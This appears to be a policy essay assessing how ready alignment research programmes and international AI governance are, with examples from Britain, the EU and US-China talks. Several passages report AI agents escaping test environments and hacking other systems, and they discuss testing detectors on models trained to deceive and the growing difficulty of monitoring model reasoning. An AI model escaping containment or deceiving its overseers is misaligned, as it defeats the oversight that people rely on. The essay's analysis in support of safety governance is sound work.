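A method can also have different levels for different uses. Training on people's ratings is at level 9 for making a chatbot helpful, but perhaps at level 2 or 3 for keeping a superhuman system honest, because researchers have only tried small stand-ins for that problem. A method's level can fall over time. Anthropic's safety training would have scored well until the company started building agents, which that training did not cover.

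GAO's threshold applies to committing to a finished product, and a programme can pay for research at any technology readiness level. By that standard, a government could sensibly fund a large alignment research programme today. A stricter reading of GAO's advice would have stopped the Manhattan Project, because the plutonium bomb was at about level 2 or 3 when Groves decided to build reactors for it.

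### Gates that can close

Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, popularised stage gates in the 1980s for companies developing new products. Managers divide the work into stages, each usually more expensive than the last. At the gate between two stages they decide whether to continue, stop, wait or repeat some of the work.

The main benefit of funding a programme in stages is that less money is lost if it fails. Suppose a programme has three stages costing $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion, and a 50% chance of passing each of the two gates between them. Committing to all three stages at the start costs $11.1 billion. With gates, the expected cost is $3.1 billion ($0.1 billion, plus half of $1 billion, plus a quarter of $10 billion), and the programme still reaches the last stage if it passes both gates.

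That calculation assumes that the gates work, which requires someone to write down in advance which results would stop the programme and someone able to act on them. Cooper has complained that gates at many companies are weak because managers rarely cancel a project once it is under way. Resolution's gate is easy to apply because it covers staffing and computing needs, and anyone can count employees and chips. It would be much harder to say which research result should increase an alignment programme's funding from $160 million to several billion.

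Planners may find it easier to agree on what would count as a bad result than a good one. Even if no test can prove that a method for detecting deception works, a test could show that it fails. For example, one team could secretly train several models to deceive, and another could use the method to try to pick them out from a larger set. Failure would be a good reason not to proceed, but success would justify little more than another round of research, since planted deception may be easier to find than deception that arose by itself.

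### Starting from other people's results

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, distrusts plans and looks at outcomes instead. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on records of more than 16,000 projects, from dams to computer systems. Only 47.9 per cent met their budget, 8.5 per cent met both budget and schedule, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits.

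Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting, which builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People planning a project tend to concentrate on its details and forget how often similar plans went wrong. Forecasters using his method therefore gather similar finished projects, record how far each exceeded its estimate, and adjust the new estimate to match. If eight out of ten similar projects overran by 60 per cent or less, a planner who wants an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget would add 60 per cent to the estimate.

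Other researchers, including Peter Love, have disputed Flyvbjerg's cost overrun figures for transport projects. They disagree partly about which estimate to measure from, because a project that far exceeded its earliest estimate may have stayed fairly close to its final contract price.

Flyvbjerg's method relies on similar past projects, which are hard to identify for alignment. The Super Collider's estimate nearly doubled before Congress cancelled it, while the Manhattan Project cost fifteen times its original estimate. The proposed €30 billion European laboratory would cost almost €60 billion if it followed the first example and €450 billion if it followed the second. To choose between them, the forecaster must judge how much of the science is missing, which is the judgement the forecaster wanted to avoid. The method also depends on finding out whether earlier projects delivered their benefits,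 and a programme to align superintelligence might appear to have succeeded until it was too late.

The method is more useful for diplomacy, where there is a record of some past cases. Intelsat and CERN each took about three years to reach a main agreement, and ITER took 21. The treaty limiting underground nuclear tests came into force 16 years after it was signed. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years before agreeing, in November 2026, to start drafting rules on them. The median of these five is 13 years. The ozone treaties went from a general convention to dated limits on particular gases in two and a half years, and including them lowers the median to eight.

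Neither number is reliable as a forecast, because one extra case makes so much difference. The cases also measure different things and leave out talks that produced no agreement, such as those on the Baruch Plan. Still, a plan that needs a working treaty within two years requires diplomats to move faster than they did in any of these cases.

### What would make a policy ready?

Brundage initially told students that a "CERN for AI" was controversial because it went against some people's interests. He later decided this was wrong and that the biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that would address doubts about feasibility and give companies and countries a reason to join.

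He does not define his levels, but a policy scale could follow NASA's principle of asking for evidence at each step:

1. Somebody has published the idea.
2. A draft sets out the members, costs, powers and voting rules.
3. Officials, lawyers and engineers who would have to run it have tried to break the draft, and the drafters have repaired it.
4. A pilot has worked with real participants.
5. Participants have accepted a serious cost in order to keep to the rules.
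6. The arrangement has survived a breach or a change of government.

MacAskill's treaty for a joint AI project and MIRI's draft agreement to halt development are both at about the second step. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is further along, because Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it and two Labour prime ministers have kept it. But AISI requires far less of anyone than a halt would. A policy can become ready by being so modest that no one objects to it, so a high score shows that people can carry out the policy, not that it would reduce the danger.

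### A short checklist

The tools above and the record of past programmes suggest seven conditions to examine. Each needs a test that an outsider could observe, because people who want a programme to go ahead can nearly always find some evidence that it is ready.

| Condition | Observable test | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific maturity | Outside researchers correctly predict how the methods will work on the next generation of models | Good results on the models used to develop the methods |
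| Testable goal | Experts who disagree about the danger sign the same written criteria for success and failure | A mission statement |
| Resources | Contracts cover staff, computing power and access to current models until the next gate | An announcement, such as OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent |
| Authority to stop | A named body halts a real training run, or a full rehearsal of one, within days | A right to be consulted |
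| Independent review | Reviewers can enter without the goodwill of the people they review, and can publish what they find | A report that the developer may edit |
| Verification between rivals | Each country's inspectors catch a violation that the other has staged | A joint statement |
| Political durability | The commitment has survived a change of leader, or leaving it is expensive | A large majority at the launch |

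A national research programme that asks nothing of foreign rivals can do without verification, which leaves six conditions.

### Why an average score misleads

Suppose a programme needs all six conditions, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being in place when needed. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all six hold is only 26 per cent (0.8 to the power of 6), well below the 80 per cent average. Adding verification as a seventh condition with the same chance lowers the figure to 21 per cent.

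An average can hide a condition that has no chance of being met. If a programme needs six conditions, and five each have a 96 per cent chance of being met while the sixth has none, the average is 80 per cent but the programme cannot succeed. Planners should therefore look first at the weakest condition, and should not let a large budget make up for a lack of authority to stop the work.

The conditions are seldom independent. A government that takes the danger seriously is more likely to provide money, give reviewers access and create a power to stop. Suppose the chance of having such a government is 75 per cent, and each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding if there is one and a 35 per cent chance if there isn't. Each condition still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is 55 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if they were independent. Failures are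 also more informative, because after one condition fails, the chance that any other given condition holds drops from 80 to 46 per cent.

Conditions can also work against one another. Tight security may shut out independent reviewers, and a national project strong enough to enforce its rules at home may alarm the rivals it needs to negotiate with. In the extreme case, six conditions that each have an 80 per cent chance of holding could have no chance of all holding together, because their 20 per cent chances of failure add up to 120 per cent, which is enough for at least one condition to fail in every possible outcome.

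Planners can improve the odds by having a second way to meet each condition. If a developer refuses access to its models, for example, a programme might get it through a regulator. If every route independently has an 80 per cent chance of working, a condition with two routes has a 96 per cent chance of being met, and six such conditions have a 78 per cent chance of all being met.

### Where things stand in December 2026

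The size of a programme makes little difference to the first two conditions. Researchers can make measurable progress on known failures, but for systems much more capable than today's, neither a mature science nor an agreed test exists. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter of 29 November from AISI's leaders to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. They wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The other five conditions depend much more on who takes part:

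| Condition | National (Britain) | Allied | Including the US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Partly met: public money and expert staff | Partly met: money and institutes in several countries, but no joint programme | Not met |
| Authority to stop | Not met | Partly met: the EU can keep a model off its market | Not met |
| Independent review | Partly met: developers give access voluntarily | Partly met: EU law allows evaluations | Not met |
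| Verification between rivals | Not needed for research alone | Not needed among allies | Not met: only a channel for incidents |
| Political durability | Partly met | Partly met: strongest in EU law | Not met |

### A national programme

Britain has decent resources for a programme of research and testing. The latest Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Only part of the new money is for anything like alignment, because it has to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing. Burnham is also setting up and will chair a cabinet committee on AI.

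In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister said that AISI employs more than a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026). Narayan compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws to protect children working in the mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them.

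AISI has nearly the opposite problem, because it has expertise but little legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They add that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model, and think its access is under threat. In October, the AI Security Institute stated in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

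The government does not plan to change this soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want an international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law. Waiting for one makes some sense for limits on development, because Britain alone can't hold back American or Chinese companies. It is much harder to justify for access, because Britain doesn't need any other government's agreement to require developers that sell there to let AISI test their models. Such a requirement would also give Britain an example to show the countries it wants to persuade.

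Voluntary access has other limits. When Burnham took questions from a parliamentary committee on 30 November, one member, Liam Byrne, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redactions may be necessary for security, but a reader can't tell which. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. This could help if someone other than the developer decided what those experts may publish.

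The United States could pass the test of authority more easily than Britain, because most leading developers are American and subject to its laws, but it has lacked the will. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham spoke there a few hours later and offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global standards.

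### An allied programme

Among America's allies, the European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, the largest fine would be €1.5 billion. A developer that expected to win a race to superintelligence might pay that, so losing European customers would be a stronger threat.

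These powers may soon face their first serious test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover such tests, according to an October article in The Next Web.

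That dispute matters a lot for an alignment programme because a power over the European market works best when a model is released, and AI Security Institute staff warned in October that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building the model. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model from European customers but would have no say over how an American company trained the model or used it internally.

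An allied programme could also draw on bodies similar to AISI in other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries with such bodies, including France and Japan. These bodies could share tests and staff without much new law. Burnham has offered AISI's help to other governments, and the institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami.

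The G20 is an awkward forum for an allied programme, however, because the United States and China are both members. Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, but it has not yet settled the details. In a written answer of 27 November, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said the full list of priorities would come only after the summit.

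Burnham has proposed four guardrails, some much easier to check than others. Inspectors could establish whether developers report incidents quickly and let independent experts examine their work. Almost any government could claim to be making sure that AI remains a force for good. His first guardrail, that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong, is the closest to alignment itself. Governments could sign it, but AISI itself says that nobody yet knows how to keep that promise for every model. A compact built around reporting and access would be less inspiring but much easier to verify.

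Support for it is uncertain too. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. If the full G20 refuses, Britain could try to go ahead with willing countries. This coalition would find it easier to agree on tests, but it would leave out the United States and China, whose developers matter most.

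### With the United States and China

The AI companies are less of an obstacle to a global agreement than they might have been. At the AI summit in India in February, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for red lines with a way to enforce them. In May, OpenAI supported a US-led governance body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses.

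These statements make it harder for companies to oppose all oversight later. But they require very little of the companies, and they carry little weight in the checklist. A company that supports an inspectorate can keep training at full speed while governments spend years designing one. A company would provide stronger evidence by letting inspectors in before its rivals had to, or by agreeing in writing to stop a training run if inspectors told it to. The proposal for American leadership could also put China off, much as the Soviet Union distrusted an American plan to control atomic energy.

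The US and Chinese governments have moved further since the summer than many people expected. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Later that month, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and create a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each country would have to tell the other.

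Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

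The two countries still have little capacity to coordinate. In three months, they have gone from no AI dialogue to the beginnings of a joint commitment, but they have no way to check it and no agreed response to a breach. The guardrails have not reached the second step of the six-step policy scale above, because nobody has published a text.

Both governments have been restricting what the other can obtain. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, an AsiaOne report from that month, says the draft would cover running restricted models overseas, but not letting foreigners use them through a website or app. It would exempt technology already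 made public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The Chinese controls would complicate a joint programme. If American and Chinese researchers wanted to test a restricted Chinese model in a shared data centre in Singapore, for example, they would probably need a licence from Beijing. They would also want American chips, which Washington controls. Either government could stop the project by withholding approval, without openly withdrawing.

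China's export controls are some evidence that it could carry out its half of a future international agreement to limit training, though not that it wants one. To enforce export controls, a government has to know which companies hold which technologies and be able to punish those that send them abroad. It would need much the same lists, officials and legal powers to make its own companies keep to a limit on training.

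The talks on autonomous weapons show how much can remain unsettled after a first agreement in principle. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

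AI talks could go faster, especially between only two governments. The Geneva talks and the G20 both work by consensus, so a single country can hold up all the others. If the goal is a limit that both the United States and China will enforce, that is a reason to expect more from their dialogue than from the Manchester Compact. The compact could be better at spreading tests and reporting rules among other countries.

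A national or allied programme that works on known failures, basic science and verification methods could start now. A programme that needs the United States and China to hold back fails several of the tests, and more money would not help it pass any of them.

### What waiting costs

AI development continues while a programme with a poor score waits to improve it. AISI's letter to Burnham described companies using AI to build their next models, and evidence that this is accelerating development. Faisal gives one measure from the letter: OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding equity. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

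If Kokotajlo's median forecast of late 2028 for fully automated AI research is right, and the chance is the same every month until then, the chance that it will happen before the leaders meet is a little over one in four. Other forecasters expect it later. Full automation would leave much less time for each remaining step, though it would not immediately make a research programme useless.

Delaying a programme is worthwhile only if the gain in readiness outweighs the risk of starting too late. The programme described earlier, with six independent conditions that each have an 80 per cent chance of being in place, has a 26 per cent chance of having all six. If a year of preparation raised each condition to 90 per cent, the joint chance would double to 53 per cent, and waiting would be the better choice unless it carried more than about a 50 per cent risk of making the programme too late. If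 the year raised each condition only to 82 per cent, the joint chance would be 30 per cent, and waiting would be the worse choice if that risk exceeded about 14 per cent.

Waiting can also lower some scores, because the reasoning of newer models is becoming harder to monitor and a company with a more valuable product has more to lose from a halt. Other scores may rise with time. Burnham told the committee that even people in the laboratories were becoming worried about the pace and the lack of guardrails, and a worse incident might persuade governments even though earlier ones did not.

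Planners can usually start a programme in stages. A government can fund the research now, require a readiness review before any dangerous training, and prepare the institutions needed to pass that review while the research continues. This is dangerous only if the first stage creates so much momentum that no one will halt the programme at the review. The first stage should therefore have a small enough budget, and produce results useful enough on their own, that ministers could stop there without embarrassment.

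### Preparations that are useful either way

Some preparations would be worth making whether or not an agreement is reached, and however hard alignment turns out to be. Security is the clearest example. Brundage wants governments to build the capacity to protect models against the most capable states even if nobody ever sets up a joint laboratory. He describes today's AI data centres as either large and insecure or small and secure. Better security would help the leading developer keep its lead if there were no agreement, and would stop a country outside any agreement from stealing a model that members had promised not to build.

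Readiness depends partly on more secure chips. Some chips already have a protected area that keeps a model encrypted from the rest of the machine, but Brundage explains that a full-sized frontier model does not fit inside it. Individual companies have little power to demand better security from Nvidia, the main chip designer, because they are all competing for its products. Governments could require it or pay for it.

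Tamper-proof trackers and identification numbers would also give governments more choices. At present, Brundage writes, a country that does not trust a buyer can either sell chips in return for a signed promise or not sell at all. Trackable chips would allow sales with conditions. They would also let governments count chips under a treaty, and could help catch smugglers without one. These features would reduce privacy and control, since whoever runs the tracking system learns a great deal about other people's computing, so governments would have to decide who may see the data.

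A legal right for independent evaluators to examine frontier models would be useful however hard alignment proves to be. If it is easy, their tests could show regulators which models are safe to release quickly. If it is hard, they might be the first people outside a company to find out. Having friendly experts regularly attack data centres to test their security would also help any programme that holds dangerous models. Brundage suggests America's National Security Agency for this, but warns that giving intelligence agencies too large a role could make a project meant for the whole world look like a tool of one state.

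The new channel between Washington and Beijing also needs routine preparation. Officials could agree on a list of events that each country must report, such as an AI agent breaking into the other's computer systems or the theft of a frontier model. They could then run exercises with invented incidents to test whether messages reach the right people and whether engineers on both sides understand them the same way. This would help even hostile governments, which might otherwise mistake an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack.

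Large computing centres for a future joint project do not belong on the same list. They would be essential if the programme had to train frontier models and an agreement held, but if no agreement were reached, their owners could use them to race to build more powerful AI.
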